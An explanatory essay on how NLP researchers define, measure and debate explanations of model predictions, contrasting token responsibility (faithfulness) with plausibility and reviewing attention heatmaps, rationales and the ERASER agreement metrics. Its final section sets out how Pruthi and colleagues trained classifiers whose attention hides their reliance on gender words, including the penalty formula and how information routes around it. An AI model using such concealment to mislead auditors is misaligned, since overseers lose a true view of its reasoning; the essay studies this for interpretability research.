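# Token responsibility as a definition of explanation in NLP: how it is measured, tested and compared with plausibility

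## What it means to hold an input token responsible for a prediction

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with programs for human language, such as translators, spam filters and chatbots. Most of these programs now run on neural networks, which compute their answers from millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers therefore build methods that explain a single prediction, and a very common kind in NLP marks the input words that mattered. Token responsibility is one account of what "mattered" means. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model processes text. It is responsible for a prediction to the extent that, in this input, it actually led this model to this output. Under a rival account, plausibility, the marked words need only make sense to a reader as grounds for the answer.

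### From a film review to a probability

The debate over the word "responsible" developed around text classifiers, models that sort a text into one of a few fixed classes. For example, a classifier with two classes, positive and negative, might receive the review "what a waste of time". These words come from a longer review that *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) uses as its opening example. The classifier first splits the text into five tokens. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers set during training, in a table. At this stage "waste" has the same embedding in every sentence.

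The next part of the network, the encoder, puts each token in context. In the classifiers of the 2019 debate, it was usually a bidirectional LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that processes the text one token at a time, once in each direction, keeping a running summary. For each position $t$, it produces a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, which combines the two passes.

The classifier now has five vectors and needs one. Attention supplies it, as a weighted sum. A small learned function gives each hidden state a score $e_t$, an operation named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the model sums the hidden states in those proportions:

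$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(e_k)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t h_t$$

Training sets the matrix $W$ and the vector $v$ along with the model's other parameters. The attention weight of position $t$ is $\alpha_t$. If there is a second text, such as a question about a passage, the score has an extra term for it. A final layer then converts $h_\alpha$ into a probability for each class.

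As a made-up example, if the five scores are 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1, their exponentials are 1, 1, 7.4, 1 and 2.7. Dividing each exponential by their total gives weights of roughly 0.08, 0.08, 0.56, 0.08 and 0.21. The third token, "waste", gets more than half of the weight.

The weight 0.56 multiplies $h_3$, which combines "waste" with its context, so it doesn't measure the share that "waste" alone had in the decision. The encoder has already mixed information from "what a" and "of time" into $h_3$, and some information from "waste" into the other four vectors. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, an article by Wiegreffe and Pinter for lay readers, illustrates this with rough figures in which the vector at "movie" might be only 80 percent "movie", with the other 20 percent coming from "the" and "good". Even this illustration makes attention look easier to interpret than it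 is, because an LSTM is nonlinear and its hidden states do not really divide into percentages. The transformers behind today's language models have many layers of attention where these classifiers have one, so they repeat the mixing many times.

### Heatmaps and rationales

A heatmap shades each input token according to its attribution score, which is a method's estimate of how responsible the token is for the prediction. Attention weights are one of many possible sources of these scores. In the heatmap that Jain and Wallace drew from attention weights for their example review, the shading suggests that "waste" is the main reason the model gave the review a firmly negative score of 0.01.

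A rationale is cruder than a heatmap because each token is either in or out. You can make one from a heatmap by keeping only the few darkest tokens. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built a model that selects its own rationales. One network, the generator, selects words from the input, and a second, which they call the encoder, makes the prediction from those words alone. They required a rationale to be short and sufficient, meaning that $\text{enc}(\text{gen}(x))$ is nearly equal to $\text{enc}(x)$. To make the selections readable, they also penalized isolated words, so that the generator tends to select phrases. In their example, a beer gets five stars for look, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" from its review.

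Some models use one network, the generator, to select words from a text and a second network to make a prediction from only those words. Jain and Wallace described the selected words as responsible for the model's output "by construction". This is nearly right, because the second network cannot use a word it never receives. But the generator reads the whole text, so an unselected word may have influenced which words it selected.

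*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets that also contain rationales produced by people, who highlighted the snippets that support the right answer. One dataset consists of 2,000 film reviews. Its original annotators had not always marked all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues paid for exhaustive marking of part of it. A long negative review may contain a dozen critical phrases, any two of which would be enough to classify it, so "enough evidence" and "all the evidence" can be very different sets. Human rationales are made without a model and record why a person would call a review negative.

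### How "responsible" became a definition

Researchers were already calling inputs "responsible" for predictions before the debate over attention. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) described finding the pixels in a photograph that were responsible for the label a network picked, and loosely defined attribution as "assigning the blame (or credit)" for an output to the input's features. "Blame" has no moral sense here, but the paper drew on the way people use it in everyday life. When people blame a cause, they tacitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A claim of responsibility therefore needs a baseline, a neutral input that represents the token's absence.

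The word "responsible" became prominent in NLP through Jain and Wallace's criticism of the many papers that had presented attention heatmaps as explanations of predictions. This practice relied on the assumption that words with high attention weights are "responsible for model outputs", which, as far as Jain and Wallace knew, nobody had formally evaluated. For their film review, they could construct a second set of weights that fell on "was" instead of "waste" and left the prediction at 0.01. They wrote that "both waste and was cannot simultaneously be responsible". Elsewhere they put the word in quotation marks to warn about how others used it. They said they were testing whether attention weights show why the model made its prediction.

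The definition of explanation as token responsibility comes partly from Jain and Wallace's critics. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued that whether attention explains anything depends on what explanation means. They concluded that Jain and Wallace had defined it as measuring the "responsibility" of each input token for a prediction. They also restated this more plainly as the question of whether high attention weights on certain parts of the input lead the model to make its prediction.

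Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently at the same time, ended with similar wording in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They found attention a less than optimal way of identifying "which attended elements are responsible for an output". The attended elements are the vectors $h_t$, and they deliberately left aside everything before the attention layer. They therefore asked about the responsibility of hidden states, which they considered an easier standard to meet than the responsibility of words.

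A year later, Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, read the three studies as all examining whether attention weights faithfully represent each input token's responsibility for the prediction. This reading ignores the difference just mentioned, but it gave the field a compact statement. Bastings and Filippova called it a "narrow definition" of explanation, under which an explanation accurately points to the most important input tokens. They added that it naturally suits a model's developer, who wants to know what the model does whether or not it agrees with human intuition. They also noted that input saliency methods, an older family of techniques, already had this aim.

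Recent papers still use this wording. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes understanding a model as locating the elements "responsible for a specific prediction", and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) defines a rationale as the part of a text "determined to be responsible for the prediction".

### The definition in notation

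Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the input tokens and let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that model $f$ gives to class $c$. Under the responsibility definition, an explanation is a list of attribution scores, one per token:

$$A(f, x, c) = (r_1, \dots, r_n) \in \mathbb{R}^n$$

Each $r_i$ is a claim that $x_i$, at its position in $x$, contributed this much to the output of the model $f$ for $c$, and that claim can be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) also uses the word "claims" for what a heatmap conveys.

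A token's responsibility depends on the classifier $f$ and the input $x$, but not on the correct answer. Two classifiers that give the same answer may have reached it through different tokens, and "waste" may largely determine the prediction in one review but have little effect in another. If the classifier calls a glowing review negative, some tokens led it to that prediction, and a good explanation identifies them. Serrano and Smith explicitly say that a model can be wrong and still be interpretable, as long as the explanation of its error is accurate.

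The formula doesn't state the condition under which $r_i$ is true, so a program that returned random numbers would have the right form. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, a study of models that write text, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) state such a condition separately. They first define an attribution method as any function that assigns each part of the input a score signifying its influence. They then specify that a part has influence if removing it would substantially affect what the model writes.

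None of the 2019 papers took that second step for the word "responsible", and each team chose measures instead. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients, which express how steeply the output changes when a token's vector changes slightly, and with the effect of leaving a token out. They warned readers not to treat these measures as ground truth. Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero and checked whether the decision changed, while Wiegreffe and Pinter trained rival models with different attention. Serrano and Smith came closest to a definition. Their gold standard was the smallest set of attention weights whose removal changes the decision, but they explained that they could not compute it because there are too many subsets to test. Five tokens have 31 non-empty subsets, and a text of 179 tokens, the average length in Jain and Wallace's film-review data, has about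 $8 \times 10^{53}$.

What "responsible" means therefore depends largely on the measure. A classifier might be so confident that "what a waste of time" is negative that slightly changing the vector for "waste" makes no difference, even though deleting the word would flip the prediction. The gradient would then assign "waste" almost no responsibility, while deletion would assign it nearly all. Both numbers are correct calculations, and the word "responsible" doesn't determine which one to prefer. Classifiers are also the easy case. Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that a classifier has a single output to explain and only the input's features to attribute it to, whereas a model that writes text feeds each word it produces back in as input.

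### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. A heatmap is unfaithful if it shades a token that made no difference to the model or fails to shade one that did.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Researchers often measure it by how closely the explanation matches rationales that people have marked, which requires no access to the model's workings.

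An explanation in terms of responsibility succeeds when it is faithful, even if it is quite implausible. Suppose that "time" appeared mostly in the bad reviews in the training data, and that the classifier came to rely on it. For "what a waste of time", the correct heatmap would shade "time", even though this would look like a malfunction and nearly every reader would be satisfied with shading "waste" instead. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a system that forecasts rain and explains that the god of thunder is angry. If the system really bases its forecasts on that belief, the explanation is faithful, and it is the one its designer most needs to hear. It is also easy to build a system whose explanations are plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to produce a justification for each of a model's decisions.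 These justifications may read well, but there is no guarantee that they reflect how the model decided.

Faithfulness, like responsibility, has been hard to define precisely. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent, formal definition in 2020. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) still judged most treatments informal and proposed two conditions. First, the scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model, for instance by masking a token. Second, the model's training must have prepared it for that kind of intervention, since otherwise the result shows only how the model reacts to strange input. Under these conditions, an attribution method is faithful only to a particular model, for a particular set of interventions, up to a particular error. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with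 Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls faithfulness an "open validation problem" because the tests in use rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

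## The case for requiring responsibility, and the sense in which it is stricter

Readers who see "waste" shaded dark in a heatmap usually conclude that the classifier relied on that word, and they may be wrong. The case for the responsibility definition rests mostly on this risk of error. Its proponents also give examples of what happens when everyone believes a wrong conclusion.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since it carries legal consequences. An implausible explanation might at least have made the judge suspicious. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) describes a model that Pruthi and colleagues trained to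 put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using them for its predictions. Anyone who checked its attention heatmaps for gender bias would have seen no sign of it. Lyu and colleagues exclude unfaithful explanations from their definition of an explanation.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reached a similar view by considering the law. European regulators were then proposing to give people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them, and Lipton asked how anyone could prove such an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". To contest a decision, people need an explanation that contains statements that could turn out to be false. A loan applicant who is told that the model rejected the application because of a high debt ratio can ask someone to rerun it with a lower one. The applicant has no comparable way to contest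 an explanation that only has to sound reasonable. Lipton also pointed out that people already give such explanations, as when universities credit admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", which often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

### The argument from goal and user

Bastings and Filippova started by asking, more practically, what people want from an attention heatmap and who will read it. Many papers didn't specify either. Where Bastings and Filippova could find or infer a goal, it was often to learn which input words mattered most for the prediction. The implied reader was typically a developer of the model, who may want to improve it and so needs the actual reasons for its predictions, even if they look odd.

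Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that Zech and colleagues noticed their neural network was relying on the word "portable" in an X-ray image instead of the medical content. A heatmap drawn to please a radiologist would have shaded the anatomy and hidden the fault. Lyu and colleagues mention a comparable problem in text. On some datasets, models that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first do decently when given only the second. If a model has learned this shortcut, a correct heatmap leaves the first sentence almost blank. That would show the developer that the dataset is flawed, even though it looks like a bug in the heatmap.

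With the goal and the user fixed in this way, Bastings and Filippova thought it impossible to argue for attention weights over input saliency methods. Saliency methods typically follow the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight reflects a single point in it, after the encoder has mixed the inputs. They were unconvinced by the usual defence of attention, that it is convenient, because a developer can compute gradients with one extra line of code and one backward pass. They also found it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

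Bastings and Filippova said their argument was conditional. With a different user and goal, attention may become a useful explanation, and they cited a study in which attention trained on human rationales helped people finish a task faster. The argument also doesn't show that any saliency method succeeds. They endorsed none and noted that some had proved unreliable. Their restriction to developers seems too narrow, because the judge and the loan applicant will also act on a belief about the model's reasons and need that belief to be true.

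### What the definition requires

By definition, an explanation in terms of responsibility has to hold for wrong predictions as well as right ones. This rules out the common practice of testing explanations against correct answers supplied by people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not use such answers, because they bring in ideas about what the model should have done. Rudin complains that papers tend to show explanations only for correctly labelled examples, which gives readers false confidence in both the explanation and the model.

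A second requirement is that changing the named tokens should change the output. Usually, a researcher tests this by erasing the tokens with the highest scores and expecting a different decision, or erasing those with the lowest scores and expecting the same one. Lyu and colleagues add that if a token has a positive score for a class, removing it should make the model less confident in that class. Jain and Wallace instead left the words in place and moved the attention, reasoning that shifting it to very different words should change the prediction. Erasing "waste" tests whether the word mattered, while moving attention away from it tests whether the attention to it mattered, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

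Jain and Wallace also expected attention weights to agree with other measures of influence, such as gradients. This is weaker support than it looks, because they admitted that how strong the agreement should be is subjective. Gradients and deletion can also disagree about "waste" when the classifier is very confident, and then no set of scores can agree with both. Poor agreement with several measures at once is therefore a reason to suspect a set of scores, but it doesn't prove the scores wrong.

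The most contested requirement is exclusivity, that very different explanations should not fit the same prediction equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that it makes sense under the responsibility definition. They reasoned that if a model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, studying the weights doesn't tell us how the model got from input to output. But they held that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second one does not make the first false. Jain and Wallace conceded that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but thought the model should then highlight all of them. They allowed that someone else might be satisfied with one that is merely sufficient.

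If we fix the model, the input and the measure of influence, each token has one true score, so two different heatmaps cannot both be correct. But several tokens can still be responsible at once, as in a long review full of complaints. Different processes can also produce the same output. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which all return the same sorted list by different steps. An accurate account of one algorithm doesn't become false because another exists. Jain and Wallace's remark that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible is therefore too strong as a general rule about tokens. It works better as an objection to two heatmaps that each present a single word as the main reason.

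### Stricter than what?

Wiegreffe and Pinter called this definition "more rigorous". They aligned it with a passage by Lipton on transparency and with what Rudin calls interpretability. They summarized both as human understanding of the whole model rather than its parts, but neither source fits very well.

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which extract other useful information from a finished model. Transparency comes in three kinds:

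- **Simulatability:** a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". Given the input and the model's parameters, they could work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

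Wiegreffe and Pinter cite the passage where Lipton introduces simulatability as transparency in the strictest sense. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, likewise ranks simulatability highest, since a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

A list of token scores falls far short of making a model transparent. For an average film review in Jain and Wallace's data, the list has 179 numbers, whereas the classifier has embeddings for 13,916 words, as well as an encoder and an attention layer. A reader could know all 179 scores and still be unable to predict what the model would do with the next review. Lipton classifies saliency maps as post-hoc explanations, which he distinguishes from transparency, and warns that they are only local, since changing one pixel of an image may produce a very different map.

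The mismatch may go back to Jain and Wallace. They introduced their study as being about "transparency", citing Lipton, but they asked the much narrower question of why a model made a particular prediction.

Rudin treats interpretability as a property of the model's form, which designers constrain to make the model useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. The right constraints vary by domain. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules, simple enough for anyone to apply by hand, for predicting whether someone will be arrested again. It predicts an arrest for males aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 factors. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model or rule that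 summarizes a black box. Rudin also criticized saliency maps because they show which parts of the input a network relies on but not what it does with them. Even a perfectly accurate list of responsible tokens would not show what the model does with those tokens.

Even full transparency wouldn't always settle which inputs were responsible. The first of the three rules applies only to people who are both male and aged 18 to 20. A reader can understand that rule completely and still have to decide how to divide the credit between age and sex.

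Rudin's demand for faithfulness does support the responsibility definition. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with the rule that the person will be arrested "because they are black", but this rule would misdescribe how the first model computes them. Rudin proposes building interpretable models, whose explanations are faithful from the start, instead of explaining black boxes. Madsen and colleagues pursue a similar programme for language models. They object that attribution methods are applied to models that were not trained for such explanations, and that these methods often measure only local sensitivity. Jacovi and Goldberg would still test models that are claimed to be inherently interpretable, since researchers once made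 the same claim about attention.

A more charitable reading of "the model as a whole" is that an explanation must take account of the whole model, without anyone having to understand all of it. This fits the responsibility definition, because a token's responsibility covers its effect through the entire network, from the embedding to the output, whereas an attention weight belongs to one component. However, it requires a good deal less than Lipton or Rudin had in mind.

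### True but absurd, convincing but false

An explanation can be responsible without being plausible, or plausible without being responsible, so responsibility is also not a stricter form of plausibility. Lyu and colleagues give the extreme example of a copy of all the model's weights, which would be perfectly faithful but plausible to nobody. At the other extreme, people's own reasons, presented as the model's, would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

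Lipton recalls a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. This fit the data, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. "Low risk, because the patient has asthma" was true of the model, but it sounds absurd, so an explanation edited for plausibility would have left the asthma out. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive.

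But false explanations can look just as odd. If a heatmap for a sentiment classifier shades "the" and "a" but not "awesome", the classifier may rely on those words because of a quirk in its training data, or the heatmap may be wrong. Lyu and colleagues note that both are possible, and you can't tell which is true from the heatmap alone.

Usefulness doesn't show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that shades random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking heatmaps more and so make better decisions, even though every heatmap misstates what the model relied on. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes a related problem in current models that write out their reasoning. The text may be a valid route to the answer and convince readers without being the computation that produced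 the answer.

Responsibility is the stricter requirement because it is harder to prove. People's approval of an explanation is evidence that it is plausible, but cannot establish responsibility. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation wouldn't need one. The evidence has to come from the model, and much of it cannot prove an explanation right. According to Lyu and colleagues, failing a test of a necessary condition disproves faithfulness, whereas passing all such tests only makes it more credible.

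Some researchers ask for both properties. Serrano and Smith wrote that a model is interpretable only if its explanations make sense to people and give the true reasons for its decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats faithfulness and plausibility as complementary and adds a third dimension, whether the explanation helps users achieve their goals. Asking for both is stricter because it rules out every explanation that fails either requirement. But if a classifier bases its decision on the word "time", the accurate heatmap fails the combined test because it makes little sense to people, even though the fault lies with the classifier.

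### The demands in order of strength

Serrano and Smith offered the beginnings of a scale. They called their own question, which concerned only the hidden states, the "lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet", and Jain and Wallace's, which goes all the way back to the input, "a higher bar". If we add the other demands, the order from weakest to strongest is roughly this:

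1. The scores reflect how much each hidden state affected the output.
2. The scores reflect how much each input token affected the output, including its effects through the encoder.
3. No very different set of scores fits the same prediction equally well.
4. A person can follow the model's entire computation.

Each of these levels applies in the same way whether the prediction was right or wrong. Agreement with other measures is evidence that scores have met the first or second demand, so it is not a separate level.

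A method can sometimes meet a later demand without meeting an earlier one. A gradient heatmap, for example, could be right about tokens without assigning any scores to hidden states. Attention weights, however, act directly on the hidden states, so if they misrepresent the importance of those states, they could be right about the tokens only by luck. The second demand is the responsibility definition itself. The third goes beyond it unless the model, the input and the measure are all fixed, and the fourth is Lipton's simulatability. Bastings and Filippova recognized that meeting the second demand falls well short of a full explanation. They wrote that a set of separate token weights is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense", and that looking at the input tokens alone will hardly ever fully show why a deep network made its prediction.

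## The case for accepting a plausible explanation

Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, defends plausible explanations of software by comparing them to the reasons people give for their own actions. People can't observe how their brains decided, so when someone asks "why did you do that?", they invent a story that fits what they know about themselves, and they mean it to be informative. Listeners accept the story, knowing that it doesn't exactly reflect the neural processes behind the action. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) also appeals to the intuition that people communicate well by stating plausible motives, even when they have no conscious access to the real process.

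Riedl is concerned with robots and other systems that work around people with no training in computer science. An accurate description of such a system may not help these people. Riedl gives the example of a program, trained by trial and error, which reports that in numerous trials the action it took had the highest likelihood of maximizing future reward. That may be true, but the same statement could apply to nearly everything the program does. Riedl's alternative is to collect explanations from people doing a similar task, then train a second network to translate the program's internal state into explanations like theirs. These explanations are also called rationales, but they are sentences rather than marked tokens. According to Riedl, Ehsan and colleagues found that these rationales gave non-experts feelings of trust, rapport and comfort with the systems they were operating.

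Riedl also says that non-experts mostly want a remedy when something goes wrong, which fits the argument less well. To choose a remedy, an operator needs to know whether a sensor failed or the training data were biased, and a merely plausible explanation may be wrong about the cause. Riedl concedes that rationales are "probably only one part of the solution", because an operator who asks for details can't get them from a rationale.

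### If every explanation leaves something out

Wiegreffe and Pinter cite Rudin alongside Riedl, and report that Rudin defines explainability as "simply a plausible (but not necessarily faithful) reconstruction" of how a model decided. This fairly summarizes what Rudin thinks explanation methods deliver, but Rudin meant it as a complaint. Rudin (2018) writes that "Explanations must be wrong" in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the full version of the workshop paper discussed above. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation in any case. Rudin would rather call most such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

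Someone who defends plausibility can accept Rudin's premise and draw the milder conclusion that, if every account of a large network is incomplete, we may as well pick one that people can use, at least where little is at stake. But an explanation can be incomplete without being false. A heatmap of "what a waste of time" leaves out how the classifier combined "waste" with "time", but it can still correctly show that both words mattered. Rudin's argument is about second models that imitate a whole black box, and it doesn't show that every statement about a single prediction must be false.

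Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that attention gives only "an explanation" avoids this problem because it depends on what the explanation is for. A binary classifier reduces the 179 attention weights of an average film review to a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to produce the same number. They argue that the exclusivity requirement no longer applies if the aim is a plausible rationale. On this view, human evaluation is needed instead, and an explanation can still fail it by being implausible. Jain and Wallace did no human evaluation.

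### Highlights as evidence about the text

Plausibility is easiest to defend when the highlighted words are presented only as evidence from the text, not as an account of how the model reached its answer. In one of the ERASER datasets from DeYoung and colleagues, the model reads clinical trial reports averaging 4,761 tokens and has to say whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or did neither. A doctor who receives the answer with one sentence highlighted can read that sentence and see whether it supports the answer. If it does, the doctor has a reason to accept the answer even if the model reached it some other way. The highlight can still mislead, for example if the next paragraph contradicts the highlighted sentence, but the doctor can check that too.

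Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested highlights of roughly this kind. They trained two versions of a classifier on 1,800 film reviews in which people had marked the sentences that supported the verdict. Both versions weighted each sentence and combined the sentences in proportion to their weights. One learned its weights from the human rationales, while the other learned ordinary attention without them. Crowd workers then compared the two versions on 166 new reviews that both had classified correctly. For each review, they saw two copies, each with one version's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the verdict.

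The workers preferred the version trained on rationales for 43 percent of the reviews and ordinary attention for 20 percent, and found the two equal for the rest. They preferred ordinary attention to three random sentences by 57 percent to 16. In the examples that Strout and colleagues print, ordinary attention tends to pick sentences about the plot, while the version trained on rationales picks sentences like "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". Training on rationales also raised accuracy slightly, from 88.5 to 90 percent.

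Bastings and Filippova cited this study as evidence of faster work, but it measured the workers' preferences, not their speed. It also left out the reviews that the models got wrong. Strout and colleagues looked at a few reviews that both versions got wrong, and noticed that the version trained on rationales highlighted sentences supporting the wrong verdict, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences supporting the right one. They considered the sample too small for a conclusion, but asked whether users might be better off with an explanation that casts doubt on the decision. The less persuasive highlights could well be more useful to a reader who is checking the answer.

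### How researchers measure plausibility

User studies like this one are slow and expensive, so researchers often compare a method's output with rationales that people have already marked. DeYoung and colleagues use three measures for this comparison. Suppose people mark "waste of time" in "what a waste of time", and a method selects "waste" and "time", the two tokens with the highest weights in the made-up attention example at the start.

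**Token-level F1** combines precision, the share of the selected tokens that people also marked, with recall, the share of the people's tokens that the method selected. Here precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/3, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 2/3}{1 + 2/3} = 0.8$$

**Intersection over union** (IOU) compares whole spans. It divides the number of tokens two spans share by the number they cover together. DeYoung and colleagues count a match if the result is above 0.5, then compute an F1 score from the matches. The method selected two separate spans of one token each, and each has an IOU of 1/3 with "waste of time". Neither is a match, so a selection with a token-level F1 of 0.8 gets an IOU F1 of 0.

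**The area under the precision-recall curve** (AUPRC) is for methods that score every token. Precision and recall are calculated each time the cut-off is lowered. With the example's weights of 0.08, 0.08, 0.56, 0.08 and 0.21, precision stays at 1 as "waste" and then "time" pass the cut-off, and falls to 3/5 when the three tied tokens pass at once. Averaging precision over the three marked tokens gives about 0.87.

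All three measures depend on people agreeing on what to mark. DeYoung and colleagues checked this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Dataset | Task | Cohen's kappa | Token F1 | Documents checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a Wikipedia passage | 0.62 | 0.62 | 199 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question using common sense | 0.62 | 0.65 | 100 |
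| Movie Reviews | Classify a review as positive or negative | 0.71 | 0.80 | 96 |
| MultiRC | Judge answers to a question about several sentences | 0.73 | 0.75 | 99 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.80 | 9,807 |
| FEVER | Check a claim against source texts | 0.85 | 0.87 | 24 |

The seventh dataset, the clinical trials, has no agreement figure, because DeYoung and colleagues didn't pay for several doctors to mark the same reports. They call the agreement substantial or better throughout, but it is probably a little lower than it looks. For BoolQ, the film reviews and e-SNLI, they compared each person with a majority vote that included that person's own. The highest figure, for FEVER, comes from only 24 documents. The e-SNLI annotators also had to follow rules about which of the two sentences to highlight, which should make them agree more.

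How much text people mark as important depends a good deal on their instructions. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) had crowd workers mark the important words in 100 short film reviews under seven sets of instructions. Workers marked 21 percent of the text when asked for words whose removal would reduce their confidence in the verdict, and 45 percent when shown examples with long phrases highlighted.

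Chiang and Lee then scored the same explanations from five methods against each set of markings. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input, had the highest agreement with people under the removal instruction, at 0.47. With the long-phrase examples, its agreement was 0.34, below the 0.41 of plain gradients. A method may therefore win a plausibility comparison by a few points only because of how the annotators' instructions were worded.

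### Jacovi and Goldberg's replies

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that plausibility is useful for some purposes. They object to presenting it as faithfulness, or letting readers such as the judge in their example mistake it for faithfulness. Riedl's analogy is weakest on this point. Riedl's listeners know that a rationale isn't an exact account when they accept it, and they have a lifetime of experience with how people justify themselves. The judge has no comparable knowledge or experience to draw on when reading a heatmap labelled "explanation". Training may not help much, since even experts trusted explanations too readily in work by Kaur and colleagues that Jacovi and Goldberg cite.

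The other argument for plausibility is that plausible explanations are useful. Jacovi and Goldberg respond with an invented heatmap that looks more sensible when the model is right. It helps users only because its appearance correlates with the model's accuracy, and they point out that any such correlation, however small, will improve users' performance. A confidence score would help in the same way without giving users false information about tokens.

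This leads to their rule that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in tests of faithfulness, whether people rate the explanations or supply examples of correct ones. Under the same guidelines, researchers should also exclude users' performance and state which of the two properties they are measuring. Strout and colleagues' experiment meets this standard as a study of which highlights people find supportive, and would break the rule only if someone cited it to show what the classifier relied on.

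The rule counts against a company that shows a regulator a reassuring heatmap, but not against the doctor who checks a highlighted sentence, because the doctor is judging the trial report.

### Hiding reliance on forbidden words

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, built models for which such a heatmap would be false, including the one mentioned earlier that hid its use of gender words. They chose a set of forbidden tokens for each task and added a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

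$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^\top m)$$

The vector $m$ has a 1 for each forbidden token and a 0 for every other, so $\alpha^\top m$ is the total attention on forbidden tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is $0.69\lambda$ if half of the attention is on forbidden tokens, and falls to zero as that attention disappears. The formula penalizes only attention on the forbidden tokens, so it doesn't discourage the model from using them in ways that the attention weights don't reflect.

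In one task, the model read a short biography and decided whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that gender became a strong clue. An LSTM classifier with attention was right 96.4 percent of the time, and gender words received 50 percent of its attention. When it was trained on biographies without those words, its accuracy was 93.3 percent. When it was trained with a mild penalty for attending to gender words, they received 0.08 percent of its attention, and its accuracy was still 96.4 percent.

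A second task gives stronger evidence of reliance on the penalised words. Pruthi and colleagues labelled each person's gender from the pronouns alone. The classifier was 63 percent accurate without the pronouns and 100 percent accurate with them, even after the penalty had cut their share of the attention from 97 percent to less than a millionth of a percent. However, in a sentiment task where the penalty covered the whole film review, the same kind of classifier lost much of its accuracy. BERT, a larger transformer model, kept nearly all of its accuracy in that task.

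The LSTM could still use words that it hardly attended to because its encoder had already copied their information into neighbouring positions. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to zero after training, the LSTM still identified gender correctly more than 99 percent of the time. A simpler model, with no encoder to pass information along, fell to about 50 percent in the same test. This model had offset the low attention weights with much longer vectors for the pronouns.

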